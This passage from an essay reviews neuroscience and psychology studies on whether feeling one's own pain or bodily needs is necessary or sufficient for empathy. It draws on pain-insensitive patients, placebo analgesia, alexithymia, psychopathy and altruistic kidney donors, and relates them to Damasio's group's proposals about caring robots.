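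That activity can't have been a rerun of the patients' own physical pain, because they had never felt any. Jarrett (2009) explains in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that Danziger's team thought it might instead reflect how upsetting the scenes were. Grief and social exclusion also activate these regions, and the patients may have drawn on experiences of that kind. Still, the patients seemed to be doing something different from the controls. More activity in the two regions went with more physical arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain regions that people use to take another's perspective, but only among the patients. Danziger described the patients' empathy as "far from automatic".

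The researchers had instructed everyone to imagine how the person in the picture felt, according to the passage that ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes from the paper. The patients could evidently do this, but they may not do it as readily when nobody asks them to.

Other cases suggest that people can empathise to some extent with pain they have not felt themselves. *Pain suffering and the self* describes research on people born without a limb. Pictures of injuries to the limb they lacked activated their anterior insula, although they could only infer what such an injury would feel like. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety asked ordinary volunteers to empathise with patients who felt nothing during surgery but felt pain at a soft touch. The volunteers' insula and cingulate cortex also responded to these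 patients' pain. An observer who could only copy his own reactions would have responded to the surgery but not to the soft touch.

A defender of Necessity can accept all of this. Danziger's patients lack one feeling but have others they can use to form an idea of pain. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that one must have felt what the other person feels, but not against the weaker claim that one must have felt something. The weaker claim may even suit Damasio's group better, since a robot's needs would never match ours exactly.

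### Dulling one's own pain for an hour

The best experimental support for self-simulation comes from researchers in Vienna who changed how much pain people felt and measured the effect on their empathy. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or a group that received a sham pill. A doctor told the second group that the pill was an expensive and highly effective painkiller. To convince them, the researchers then gave them fairly mild shocks and passed these off as strong.

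In the scanner, each volunteer received some electric shocks and saw signals that a woman in the room was receiving others. She worked for the researchers and was never actually shocked. The volunteers knew that she had taken no pill. They rated how much their own shocks hurt, how much they thought hers hurt, and how unpleasant it felt when she seemed to get one.

People who took the sham pill gave lower ratings on all three. Their left anterior insula and midcingulate cortex also responded less, both to their own shocks and to hers. In a second experiment, everybody took the sham pill, and half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors through which the body's own painkillers work. Naltrexone cancelled the sham pill's effect on people's own pain, and their response to the other person's pain also went back up.

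Because the researchers assigned the pills at random, this is much better evidence than a correlation. But the training with mild shocks gave the volunteers a reason to think that a "strong" shock isn't so bad. They may have inferred from their own experience that it wasn't so bad for her either, and minded less because they thought she was suffering less. That inference wouldn't require any shared feeling. The researchers also excluded ten people on whom the sham pill had no effect, so the placebo group was more suggestible than the control group.

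The same laboratory has since tried to remove the effect of belief. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and described both as a substance that improves brain scans. They predicted that naltrexone would increase people's own pain and their empathy, but both decreased, although people's estimates of how much the other person was hurting did not change significantly. The table shows the effects in all three experiments, in standard deviations.

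| Comparison | Own pain | Estimate of the other's pain | Unpleasantness at the other's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham painkiller against control, 102 people | −0.79 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Naltrexone added to sham painkiller, 50 people | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| Naltrexone alone against placebo, 35 people | −0.43 | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |

In each row, the last column moves in the same direction as the first, as self-simulation predicts. But the 2026 result is fragile. Naltrexone made no difference to how long people could hold a hand in cold water, and the drop in unpleasantness only just reached significance (two-tailed p = 0.043). A drug that dulled unpleasant feelings in general would also have produced the same results. Braunstein and colleagues argue that the drug can't simply have dampened all experience, because estimates of the other person's pain would then have fallen too.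 But the volunteers could estimate her pain without feeling anything, because they saw a picture of her pained face and a red symbol whenever she got a strong shock.

The effect also has limits. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, the Vienna group used a sham gel to reduce pain in the right hands of 45 people, who still responded to pictures of injured right hands as strongly as to pictures of injured left ones. This design would have missed the effect if the gel had dulled empathy for both hands equally. Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues (2021), in *Another’s pain in my brain*, likewise found no evidence that a sham painkiller affects the sensory side of empathy, as opposed to its unpleasantness. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), working in Beijing, found in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* that a placebo reduced the response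 to pictures of pain in the posterior insula, a brain region that handles bodily sensation. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that other laboratories have yet to replicate their laboratory's main placebo findings, though another group has reported similar results with the real painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol).

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with complete spinal injuries scored lower than healthy controls on perspective taking and empathic concern. The paper attributes this partly to their chronic pain. Each group had only 15 people. A spinal injury also cuts off sensation from much of the body, and that loss could explain the lower scores instead. Still, the result doesn't support the version of Degree in which more pain of one's own leads to more care for others.

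Danziger's patients had their whole lives to adapt to feeling no pain, while people in the Vienna experiments had only the short time that a sham pill dulled theirs. This difference can explain why the findings seem to conflict. The Vienna results suggest that people who can feel pain rely on it when they respond to others. They don't show that people who have never felt pain couldn't have learned to respond in another way. The patients are therefore the better test of whether feeling pain is necessary for responding to others.

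### Whether felt and observed pain share a code

Both lines of research depend on what activity in the insula and the midcingulate cortex means. An analysis of more than 3,500 brain-imaging studies found that these regions are among the most often active in tasks of every kind. If they respond to both felt and observed pain, their activity might only reflect that something important has happened. They also may not be essential for pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides but was still emotionally aware of pain.

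Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, therefore looked for patterns across the whole brain that track how much something hurts. They heated the forearms and feet of 28 volunteers to 46, 47 or 48 degrees, and also showed the volunteers pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. They used a pattern from earlier research for felt pain and trained a program to find a new one for observed pain, which they always tested on a person whose data had not been used in the training. Then they checked how often each pattern was stronger for the worst pain than for the mildest. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

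| Pattern | Worst against mildest heat | Worst against mildest pictured injury |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32 nor 64 per cent differed significantly from chance, so each pattern tracked one kind of pain almost perfectly but did not reliably track the other. The two kinds of pain activated overlapping parts of the insula and cingulate, as in earlier studies, but the patterns within those parts differed. The pattern for observed pain relied heavily on regions that people use to think about other people's minds, including the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex.

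If that is right, Danziger's patients may be less unusual than they seemed. Their empathy scores were related to activity in roughly this part of the brain, which perhaps everyone uses to some extent when looking at another person's injury. The match is loose, because the prefrontal areas in the two studies were not the same, and Danziger's controls showed no such relation.

Those who think the brain uses a shared code for its own pain and other people's have some good replies. A photograph of a stranger's foot may not produce the reaction that a live person in the same room does, and the Vienna experiments used a live person. Krishnan and colleagues concede that the most sensitive way to find a shared code would be to train a program on both kinds of pain at once, which they didn't do. Each point in a brain scan also averages the activity of thousands of neurons, so a scan could miss a small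 number of shared ones. *Emotional Mirror Neurons Respond to Pain in Self and Others* (Sutherland, 2019) reports that Christian Keysers's group in Amsterdam found individual cells in the rat's anterior cingulate that respond both when the rat is in pain and when it sees another rat in pain.

The dispute continued in 2025. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* divides the critics into those who think the shared activity represents something more general than pain, such as arousal or negative feeling, and those who deny any shared representation. The first view is close to that of some current defenders, such as Braunstein and colleagues, who describe sharing at several levels, from general arousal to features specific to pain. If the sharing is mostly at the general level, anyone who can feel bad about anything has the capacity it requires.

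### Feelings that people can't identify

People with alexithymia have feelings but find it difficult to identify them. A man with alexithymia might notice that something is wrong without knowing whether he is cold, hungry or anxious. Brewer, Cook and Bird (2016) proposed in *Alexithymia* that the difficulty extends beyond emotion to signals such as hunger, tiredness and temperature. *Alexithymia Is Associated With a Multidomain, Multidimensional Failure of Interoception* (Murphy, Catmur and Bird, 2017) supported this with new tests that did not involve the heart. If so, people with alexithymia have the same needs as everybody else but sense them poorly, which makes them a good group for testing Degree.

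Other researchers think this goes too far. *Clarifying the relationship between alexithymia and subjective interoception* accepts that poor interoception predicts alexithymia but denies that the two are the same. The standard questionnaire for alexithymia also measures a habit of thinking about outside events instead of feelings, and it isn't clear why poor interoception would explain that. *Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia* describes a rival hypothesis that people with alexithymia sense their bodies more keenly than others do. Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception*, combined 32 studies because the relation between interoception and alexithymia seemed to depend on which interoception questionnaire researchers had used. All 32 were cross-sectional, so they can't show whether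 poor interoception causes alexithymia.

The best-known study linking alexithymia to empathy is by Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010). As *The alexithymic brain* describes it, autistic and non-autistic people lay in a scanner while a coloured arrow signalled that their partner was about to feel pain. In both groups, the anterior insula responded less in people with higher alexithymia scores. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people than in the general population, so researchers who compare the two groups without measuring it may mistake an effect of alexithymia for an effect of autism.

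Later studies have not all agreed. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* cites a team led by Mul, which found that alexithymia helped explain why autistic and non-autistic people differed in affective empathy, but not why they differed in cognitive empathy. Another team, led by Shah, found that an autism diagnosis predicted both kinds of empathy better than alexithymia did.

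In the general population, the relation between alexithymia and empathy is fairly weak. In *Alexithymia and Empathy in Parent‐Youth Dyads*, fathers with more alexithymia reported less cognitive empathy (r = −0.24), a correlation that accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between people. *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population*, from May 2026, linked alexithymia to lower scores on tests of inferring what others think, but found no effect on how well people recognised emotions in moving faces. Danziger's patients could also read faces. A facial expression apparently gives people enough information to recognise an emotion without much help from their own feelings.

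A man who can't tell what he feels will have trouble reporting sympathy on a questionnaire, even if he feels it, so the same difficulty could lower his score on both scales. Brain scans avoid this problem, but their results can be ambiguous. The insula responded more after Singer's volunteers practised sharing distress, so a weaker response in people with alexithymia could mean that they are less distressed by their partner's pain rather than that they care less about it.

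### Counting heartbeats

The most direct test of Degree would be to measure how accurately people sense their own bodies and see whether the accurate ones are more empathic. Researchers have often done this by asking people to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. A common way to score the answers is

score = 1 − |actual beats − counted beats| / actual beats

so a woman whose heart beats 70 times in a minute and who counts 56 beats scores 0.80. A man with the same heart rate might feel nothing at all but know that a resting heart beats about once a second. If he counts seconds and answers 60, he scores 0.86.

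*Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* calls the task widely criticised. In that study, people who believed they were good at sensing their bodies had higher cognitive empathy, but not higher affective empathy. This fits poorly with self-simulation, which predicts that sensing one's own body helps most with sharing another person's feeling.

*Interoception and Empathy Impact Perspective Taking* lists some positive results. One earlier study linked interoceptive accuracy to empathy for pain, and another found that people whose brains respond more strongly to each heartbeat report more empathic concern. The second result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on people counting their heartbeats. But Ainley, Maister and Tsakiris (2015), in *Heartfelt empathy?*, found no association between heartbeat perception and empathy in four experiments. They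 measured empathy with questionnaires, a test of reading mental states from pictures of eyes, and a task that requires taking someone else's point of view. If heartbeat tasks measure interoception badly, both this null result and the positive results that rely on such tasks are weaker evidence.

### Working out pain and minding it

Nearly all the studies of pain measured how much pain participants thought another person was in or how bad that pain made the participants feel, and neither is the same as caring about that person.

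*Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 people given a sham painkiller with 45 controls. Everyone could reduce another person's pain by making a physical effort. Those on the sham painkiller made less effort when they helped, and they chose to help less often at the lowest level of help on offer. The study was preregistered, and it is the best evidence that people's own sensitivity to pain affects what they do for others.

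It is less clear why they helped less. The two groups did not differ in their reported empathy, which is odd if the pill worked by reducing it. From a statistical analysis, the researchers nevertheless concluded that people helped less because they found the other person's pain less unpleasant. If that is correct, these helpers resembled Batson's students who wanted relief, and they did less because they had less discomfort to relieve. The pill would then have weakened empathic distress, but it might not have affected empathic concern. Neither of Danziger's studies tested whether people who have never felt pain would make an effort to help.

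Those patients probably could work out that another person needed help, at least when they saw her face or someone told them what had happened. But knowing that someone is in pain doesn't by itself make anyone mind it, so something else must have made the patients care. It may have been the memory of grief or loneliness, as Danziger suggests, which would be consistent with the weaker form of Necessity. Or they may have wished other people well without matching the pain to any feeling of their own. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher speaking to Science News, asked how humans empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. Nobody has had a tail, but everybody who worries about the dog has been hurt in some other way, so the example doesn't decide between these explanations.

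The link between empathy scores and pain ratings in Danziger's patients is weak evidence that concern can exist without the matching pain and then prompt people to find out how much something hurts. In self-simulation theory, the copied pain comes first and concern grows out of it. But patients who already cared about other people may have tried harder to imagine what a fall is like, and so judged the pain more accurately. The controls could rely on their own experience of pain without trying hard, which would explain why caring more didn't change their ratings. A correlation in 12 people can't establish whether the concern came before the more accurate ratings.

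## Psychopathy, or concern for oneself without concern for others

The people in Danziger's studies could not feel pain, but they reported being no less affected by other people's emotions than controls were. People with marked psychopathy seem to show the opposite pattern. They are as easily injured as anyone and object to being injured, but they care little about injuring others. They are therefore the main human evidence against Sufficiency in its bare form. This argument assumes that they regulate and sense their own bodies normally, which some researchers now doubt.

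### How clinicians measure psychopathy

In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described a group of patients who stayed calm when most people would be anxious and who learned little from punishment. The psychologist Robert Hare wanted to study the physiology behind these traits and needed a reliable way to identify such people. He published his Psychopathy Checklist in 1980, according to *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026). For the revised version, the PCL-R, a trained rater interviews the person, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. Prison researchers usually count a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) puts the rate at 1 per cent of the population and 10 per cent of male prisoners.

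Most of the items belong to one of two factors. Factor 1 covers cold and manipulative traits such as superficial charm, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, while Factor 2 covers an impulsive, unstable and antisocial way of life. A man who steals cars on a whim and feels intense guilt afterwards could score high on Factor 2 and low on Factor 1. Factor 1 matters more than Factor 2 or the total score for the question of whether needs lead to care.

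The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised includes the item "callous/lack of empathy", so people score high partly because a rater judged that they lack empathy. Their lack of empathy is therefore not an independent finding. Researchers can still test how these people respond to harm to themselves, and whether anything makes them respond to harm to others.

### Imagining one's own injury and someone else's

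For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 men in a medium-security North American prison. On the PCL-R, 37 scored 30 or more, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The researchers matched the groups on age, race, IQ and past drug abuse. The low scorers were prisoners too, so imprisonment can't explain the differences between the groups.

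The men saw 120 pictures of hands and feet, for 1.4 seconds each. In some, a door had closed on a finger or a heavy object had landed on a toe. Others showed similar scenes without an injury. Before each block of pictures, the researchers told the men to imagine the scenes happening either to themselves or to someone else.

| Brain region | Imagining oneself | Imagining someone else |
|---|---|---|
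| Right anterior insula | Stronger response in high scorers than in low scorers | Weaker response in high scorers than in low scorers |
| Right amygdala | Response in all groups | Response in low scorers, and less of it in men with higher Factor 1 scores |
| Right ventral striatum | No difference reported | Stronger response in high scorers than in low scorers |

The insula result is the best evidence that psychopathy is a counterexample to Sufficiency. The men saw the same kinds of pictures under both instructions, which differed only in whose hand or foot they were to imagine. High scorers responded even more strongly than low scorers to the thought of their own injury, which surprised the researchers. If high scorers felt little about anything, both responses should have been weak. They resemble the possessor in the food-sharing game that could see its partner's hunger but was driven only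 by its own.

The differences were modest. Factor 1 scores correlated at −0.27 with the insula's response to another person's injury, so they accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in that response between the men. Decety and colleagues acknowledge that these regions respond to striking events in general. The strong response therefore suggests that an injury to themselves mattered to these men, but it doesn't show that they relived any pain.

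Activity in the ventral striatum is harder to interpret. The region responds when people expect a reward, and the researchers suggest that high scorers may have enjoyed the thought of someone else's pain. But its activity also rose in Singer's volunteers after they practised compassion. We therefore can't tell from this activity alone whether someone is pleased by another person's pain or feels compassion for them.

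Another study gives some support to the link with coldness. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that Seara-Cardoso's team found weaker insula responses to imagining others in pain among people with more cold and manipulative traits. People with more antisocial traits had stronger responses in that study, but among the prisoners, higher Factor 2 scores were associated with weaker responses.

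The researchers' only check that the men had followed the instructions was to question them afterwards. A man who didn't bother to picture another person would show the same weak response as a man who pictured that person clearly and felt nothing.

### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and her colleagues tried to find out whether people with psychopathy can't share another's feelings or just don't. They studied patients from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre. According to the University of Groningen, participants lay in a scanner and watched films of one person's hand touching another's in an affectionate, painful, neutral or rejecting way. They watched the films first without instructions, then again after the researchers asked them to empathise with the people in them. Finally, one of the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to locate the brain regions that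 respond to such contact.

During the first viewing, these regions were less active in the patients than in a control group. When the researchers asked participants to empathize, the difference almost disappeared. Everyone had already seen the films by then, but familiarity would be more likely to weaken a response than to strengthen it.

Christian Keysers, who supervised the research with Valeria Gazzola, concluded in the Association for Psychological Science's *'I Feel Your Pain'* that people with psychopathy are "probably equally high on ability" but don't use it spontaneously. In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014), Keysers and Gazzola distinguish this ability from propensity, the inclination to empathise without being told to, and suggest that propensity may better predict whether people make sacrifices to help others. This is plausible, because people who come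 across a stranger in trouble are seldom told to imagine how the stranger feels.

*Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a similar pattern in behaviour. People with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that explicitly require them to take someone else's perspective, and considerably worse on tasks that don't. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned men with psychopathy showed no overall deficit on tests of reading faces and mental states, although their brains responded differently from those of 18 controls. A group of 11 is too small to rule out a moderate deficit. Meffert's evidence comes entirely from brain scans, which makes her interpretation somewhat speculative, as *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* notes.

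The Dutch result also conflicts with the American study, where the high scorers' response stayed weak even though the prisoners were explicitly told to imagine someone else in pain. The Dutch patients may have had an easier task. When the researchers asked them to empathise with a person whose hand they could see, they could have imagined that the hand was their own, and the prisoners responded strongly when they imagined themselves in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that therapists might use this by having a patient imagine himself in pain as a "kick-starting technique". But if the Dutch patients imagined the hand as their own, their normal response shows mainly that they can mind an injury to themselves.

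If Keysers is right about ability, though, the combined claim would still hold, because these patients don't normally share other people's feelings. But it would need to be stricter. An agent would have to share feelings when nobody asks, and perhaps when it would rather not. Man and Damasio seem to have recognized this in 2019, when they called for an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others. In the coupling formula, the Dutch patients would be agents whose w is close to 0 until someone asks them to raise it. Researchers don't yet know whether such people also raise it unprompted when that would be useful, for instance to charm a victim.

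### Whether high scorers sense their own bodies

Damasio has long suspected that something is wrong with how people with psychopathy sense their bodies. His somatic marker hypothesis, proposed in 1994, holds that we learn from experience to have gut feelings, such as a sinking stomach, that warn us away from bad choices. Someone who doesn't get these warnings, or can't read them, would be prone to reckless and antisocial behaviour. If psychopathy starts this way, it isn't an example of having normal needs without caring about others, and it may support his view of machines.

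Gao, Raine and Schug (2012), in *Somatic aphasia*, tested part of this on 138 men from temporary employment agencies around Los Angeles. Each man had two minutes to prepare a speech about his worst faults and two minutes to give it on camera. The researchers recorded his heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Afterwards he rated how much he felt each of 14 sensations, such as a lump in the throat or "jelly legs". The main analysis compared 44 men who scored 23 or more on the PCL-R with 45 who scored 14 or less.

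Both groups reported about the same amount of sensation. Low scorers who reported more sensation had faster heart rates, but high scorers showed no such relation. The researchers suggest that high scorers may describe what they think they ought to feel. Lying doesn't seem to explain the result, which held when the researchers controlled for each man's pathological lying score.

The result is weaker than it looks. The analysis covered heart rate at four points, including a rest period before the task, and the pattern did not change significantly once the stress began. It therefore shows that low scorers with fast heart rates reported more sensations, but not that they noticed their hearts speeding up. The relation between sensations and arousal differed between high and low scorers when arousal was measured by heart rate, but not when it was measured by skin conductance. The researchers also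 calculated how far each man's reports departed from his bodily response. This mismatch was related to Factor 1, which covers coldness, only when they used skin conductance, and the correlation was just 0.19.

Nentjes, Meijer and colleagues (2013) found in *Investigating the Relationship Between Psychopathy and Interoceptive Awareness* that, among 75 male offenders with personality disorders, those who were worse at detecting their heartbeats tended to score higher on the part of the PCL-R that records antisocial behaviour. That part belongs to Factor 2, so the result has more to do with breaking rules than with coldness. Heartbeat tests are also weak evidence. Besides the problems with counting, Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* that a common test in which people judge whether tones match their heartbeats is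 a poor measure of how well people sense their heartbeats.

Other researchers have found no link between interoception and psychopathy. In *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, 515 adults rated how much attention they paid to their bodies and how accurately they sensed them. Neither rating was related to any dimension of psychopathy once the researchers controlled for alexithymia. But controlling for alexithymia would hide a connection if poor interoception makes people callous by making them unsure what they feel. An exploratory analysis found indirect links of this kind, though the researchers advise caution about them. Two studies of offenders also reported null results, but one examined fear and threat responses and the other evaluated a questionnaire about bodily sensations during anger, so they bear on interoception only indirectly.

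The most recent study separates coldness from impulsivity. Gao, Murphy and Kofler (2026), in *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits*, had 114 people, mostly young adults, play an online ball-tossing game with two other players. The others were computer-controlled, and after the first ten throws they stopped passing the ball to the participant. The researchers measured skin conductance and asked about the same 14 sensations as in 2012. A questionnaire gave separate scores for coldheartedness, self-centred impulsivity and fearless dominance, which combines boldness with resistance to stress. Their measure of accuracy was

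mismatch = standardised rise in skin conductance − standardised sensation score

so someone who reports a lot of sensation but hardly sweats gets a negative score.

Impulsive people reported more sensations than others, and more than expected from their skin conductance. Coldhearted people reported fewer sensations, but their mismatch scores were not unusual. Perhaps they pay less attention to their bodies, as the researchers suggest. Or being left out of a game may not have bothered them much, in which case they were right to report few sensations.

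The result for impulsivity is partly a product of the formula. Impulsivity correlated at 0.36 with the sensation score, which the formula subtracts. Even if skin conductance had no relation to impulsivity or to reported sensations, impulsivity would still correlate with mismatch at about −0.25, compared with the reported −0.33. Much of the apparent inaccuracy may therefore come from impulsive people rating their sensations higher.

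None of this is much evidence that callous people sense their bodies poorly. The evidence on pain supports Damasio's side better. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* reports that people in the community with strong psychopathic traits tolerate more pain than others, and that their nervous systems respond to it less. In the Vienna experiments, people who felt less pain after taking a sham pill also minded other people's pain less. People with strong psychopathic traits may always be in a milder version of that state. The prisoners' strong response to their own imagined injuries doesn't rule this out, because imagining pain is not the same as feeling it. But people who feel no pain at all reported normal emotional empathy, so reduced pain is unlikely to fully explain callousness.

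### Psychopathy as a disorder of regulating the body

The most ambitious argument on this side comes from Philip Deming and Clare Shaffer of Northeastern University, in *Brain evidence of allostatic and interoceptive dysfunction in psychopathy* (2026). Researchers have usually started from a symptom, such as a lack of empathy, and looked for its counterpart in the brain. Deming and Shaffer start instead from the idea that brains evolved to run the body, and in particular to meet its needs before they arise, which they call allostasis. For example, a runner's heart speeds up before the race starts. To do this, the brain must keep track of the body's condition, which is called interoception. Deming and Shaffer attribute both functions to a large system that extends from the brainstem to the cortex.

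They reviewed more than 20 years of MRI studies and repeatedly found differences associated with psychopathy in this system. Some of its connecting pathways seem to be in worse condition, and it behaves differently when people with psychopathy try to empathise. Deming explained the idea to Dolan (2026) in *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?* Some evidence also comes from the rest of the body. People with psychopathy often show smaller changes in heart rate and skin conductance when they expect a mild shock, and their stress hormone cortisol rises less under social pressure.

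Deming and Shaffer propose that in psychopathy the brain regulates the heart, lungs and other organs without taking enough account of the situation. If a man's body reacted to a crying child much as it reacts to a parked car, that reaction would do little to help him notice that the child matters. On this account, the lack of empathy results from a more basic problem with how the brain regulates the body. "The root problem might not be one of empathy or emotion," Deming said. He thinks most earlier theories, including those based on fear or attention, fit easily into this one.

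If they are right, psychopathy would show that concern for others fails when the regulation of the body goes wrong, which is close to what Damasio's group would predict. It would no longer show that a being with healthy homeostasis can fail to care about others. The theory would also help to explain why Cleckley's patients learned so little from punishment, when people with a keen concern for themselves should have learned more.

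Deming himself raises the main objection, that MRI findings on psychopathy "are all over the map" and usually fail to replicate. One study finds less activity in a region and the next finds more. He and Shaffer offer two explanations. A fault in a system that influences the whole brain could show up in different places in different situations, and different brain structures can do the same job in different people. Either could be true, but a theory that predicts inconsistent scans is hard to test with scans, at least when researchers average over groups of people. Deming and Shaffer want researchers to study individual brains instead.

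Another problem is that the proposed system includes three large networks of the cortex as well as deeper structures, so many differences would fall inside it even if they were scattered at random across the brain. A difference in a region that helps regulate the body also doesn't show that the person regulates his body badly, since the same region does other things. Deming told Dolan that few studies have examined bodily sensing in psychopathy directly, and that most of those studies tested whether people could perceive their heartbeats.

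Meffert's result is also awkward for the theory. If the patients responded weakly to the films because of a basic fault in how their brains handle bodily signals, it is odd that their response became nearly normal when they were asked to empathise. Deming and Shaffer could answer that the fault also affects what people attend to, and that the request directed the patients' attention for them. That would explain the result, but it would bring their theory closer to one in which the patients' main trouble is that other people's feelings don't catch their attention.

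### Having needs, sensing them and being moved by another's

Even if the theory is correct, psychopathy is still a counterexample to the unqualified Sufficiency claim. People with psychopathy get hungry, bleed and can die of cold, so they are vulnerable in the sense that matters for the claim, however crudely their brains manage the risk. Proponents would have to say instead that needs produce care only in someone who senses and regulates them well.

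Other cases in which sensing and caring come apart make this revised claim doubtful too.

| | Has needs | Senses them | Is moved by another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled agent in the food-sharing game | Yes | Exactly | No |
| People born without pain | Yes | Not pain | Yes, by their own account |
| People with alexithymia | Yes | Poorly, on one theory | Somewhat less than others |
| High scorers on the PCL-R | Yes | Disputed | Little, unless someone asks |

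The uncoupled agent shows only that good self-regulation doesn't logically require concern for others. The proponents can reply that evolution may have joined the two in animals. They can also reply that people born unable to feel pain have a fault in their nerves, while their brain systems that interest Deming and Shaffer may be working normally.

Experiments could do more than further scans to settle this. Deming suggests altering the signals from people's bodies, for example by stimulating the vagus nerve, which carries information from the internal organs to the brain, and seeing whether they then process social information differently. In some earlier studies, people with psychopathy who were trained to control activity in parts of the brain system he describes appeared to become less aggressive and impulsive. But people can become less aggressive by learning to control their tempers,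 without caring any more about others. A better test would be whether people who had learned to sense their own bodies more accurately also began to give up something for a stranger without being asked.

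## Fear sensitivity in psychopathy and in people who give a kidney to a stranger

Deming and Shaffer attribute psychopathy to a general fault in how the brain regulates the body. An older theory is that it comes from a lack of fear. The psychologist Abigail Marsh of Georgetown University has extended that theory to unusually kind people, who she thinks respond more strongly to fear than others do. If she is right, concern for others depends partly on a capacity that also protects one's own body, which would be strong human evidence for the view of Damasio's group.

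### The caring continuum

Marsh began by studying children with psychopathic traits. She told National Geographic (2018) about one boy who had thrown a fake grenade into a building full of people to terrify them. Children like him had a smaller amygdala, a part of the brain that helps to process emotion, and it responded less when they saw pictures of frightened faces. Marsh thinks a faulty amygdala makes it hard for them to feel fear, and also to recognise it in other people and empathise with it. Her explanation is close to self-simulation, applied to a single emotion.

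Evidence from people with amygdala damage seems to support her. The 2013 review *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares them with psychopathic people on many tests of fear and finds similar deficits. For example, both groups sweat less than most people while they wait for something unpleasant, and have trouble recognising fear in a face.

Marsh reasoned that if psychopathic people are at one end of a "caring continuum", people at the other end should show the opposite pattern. To find some, she advertised for people who had given a kidney to a stranger, which fewer than 350 Americans do each year. Donors have an operation for someone they may never meet, which gives researchers evidence of their generosity beyond what they say about themselves.

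### Nineteen donors

In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), Marsh and her team compared 19 donors with 20 people who had never donated an organ. They scanned participants' brains while showing them fearful, angry and neutral faces, and the donors' right amygdala responded more strongly to the fearful ones. It was also 8 per cent larger, according to Discover's *Seat of Selflessness Found in Brains of Extreme Altruists*. The donors had larger brains overall, but *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that the difference in the amygdala remained after the team adjusted for this.

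An article from Dartmouth adds that donors were better than controls at recognising fear but less sensitive to anger, and that their amygdala did not respond more strongly to angry faces. So donors don't react more to every strong expression. Only the right amygdala responded more strongly to fear, and Addington Word's *Right On* (2014) notes that nobody knows why. WGBH's *The Biology of Altruism* (2014) reports that the groups did not differ on most of the other tests.

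The groups were so small that the team could have missed moderate differences on the other tests, and it probably overestimated the differences it found. In the team's favour, it had a reason to look at the amygdala before scanning anyone.

A stronger response to frightened faces doesn't show that donors share the fear. Someone else's fright can signal danger nearby, and *Understanding amygdala responsiveness to fearful expressions through the lens of psychopathy* lists vigilance among the possible explanations for the amygdala's response. Marsh suspects that wide eyes and raised eyebrows make a frightened adult look like a baby, which draws people closer. If so, an onlooker could want to protect that person without feeling any fear.

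### Waiting for one's own pain and for a stranger's

Marsh's laboratory came closer to measuring shared fear by comparing people's responses to a threat to themselves and to a stranger. In the scanner, 25 donors and 27 controls watched live video of a woman's hand. They had just met the woman, who worked for the researchers. A tone warned that a device might soon press painfully on her thumbnail, and 6 to 15 seconds later it usually did. Other tones meant that she was safe. Before a second round, the researchers asked the participants to imagine how she felt. In the third round, the device pressed on the participants' own thumbnails.

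In *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress*, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) report that activity in the anterior insula during participants' own threat or pain overlapped with activity during a stranger's. The overlap was greater in kidney donors than in controls.

Two experiences can activate the same region in different ways, so in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019) looked for finer patterns of activity in the same scans. They trained a program to tell a participant's own threatening trials from the safe ones, and tested whether it could tell when the stranger was under threat. They also did the reverse, training it on the stranger's trials and testing it on the participant's own. In the left anterior insula, the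 program did better with donors than with controls, which suggests donors represented threats to themselves and to the stranger more similarly.

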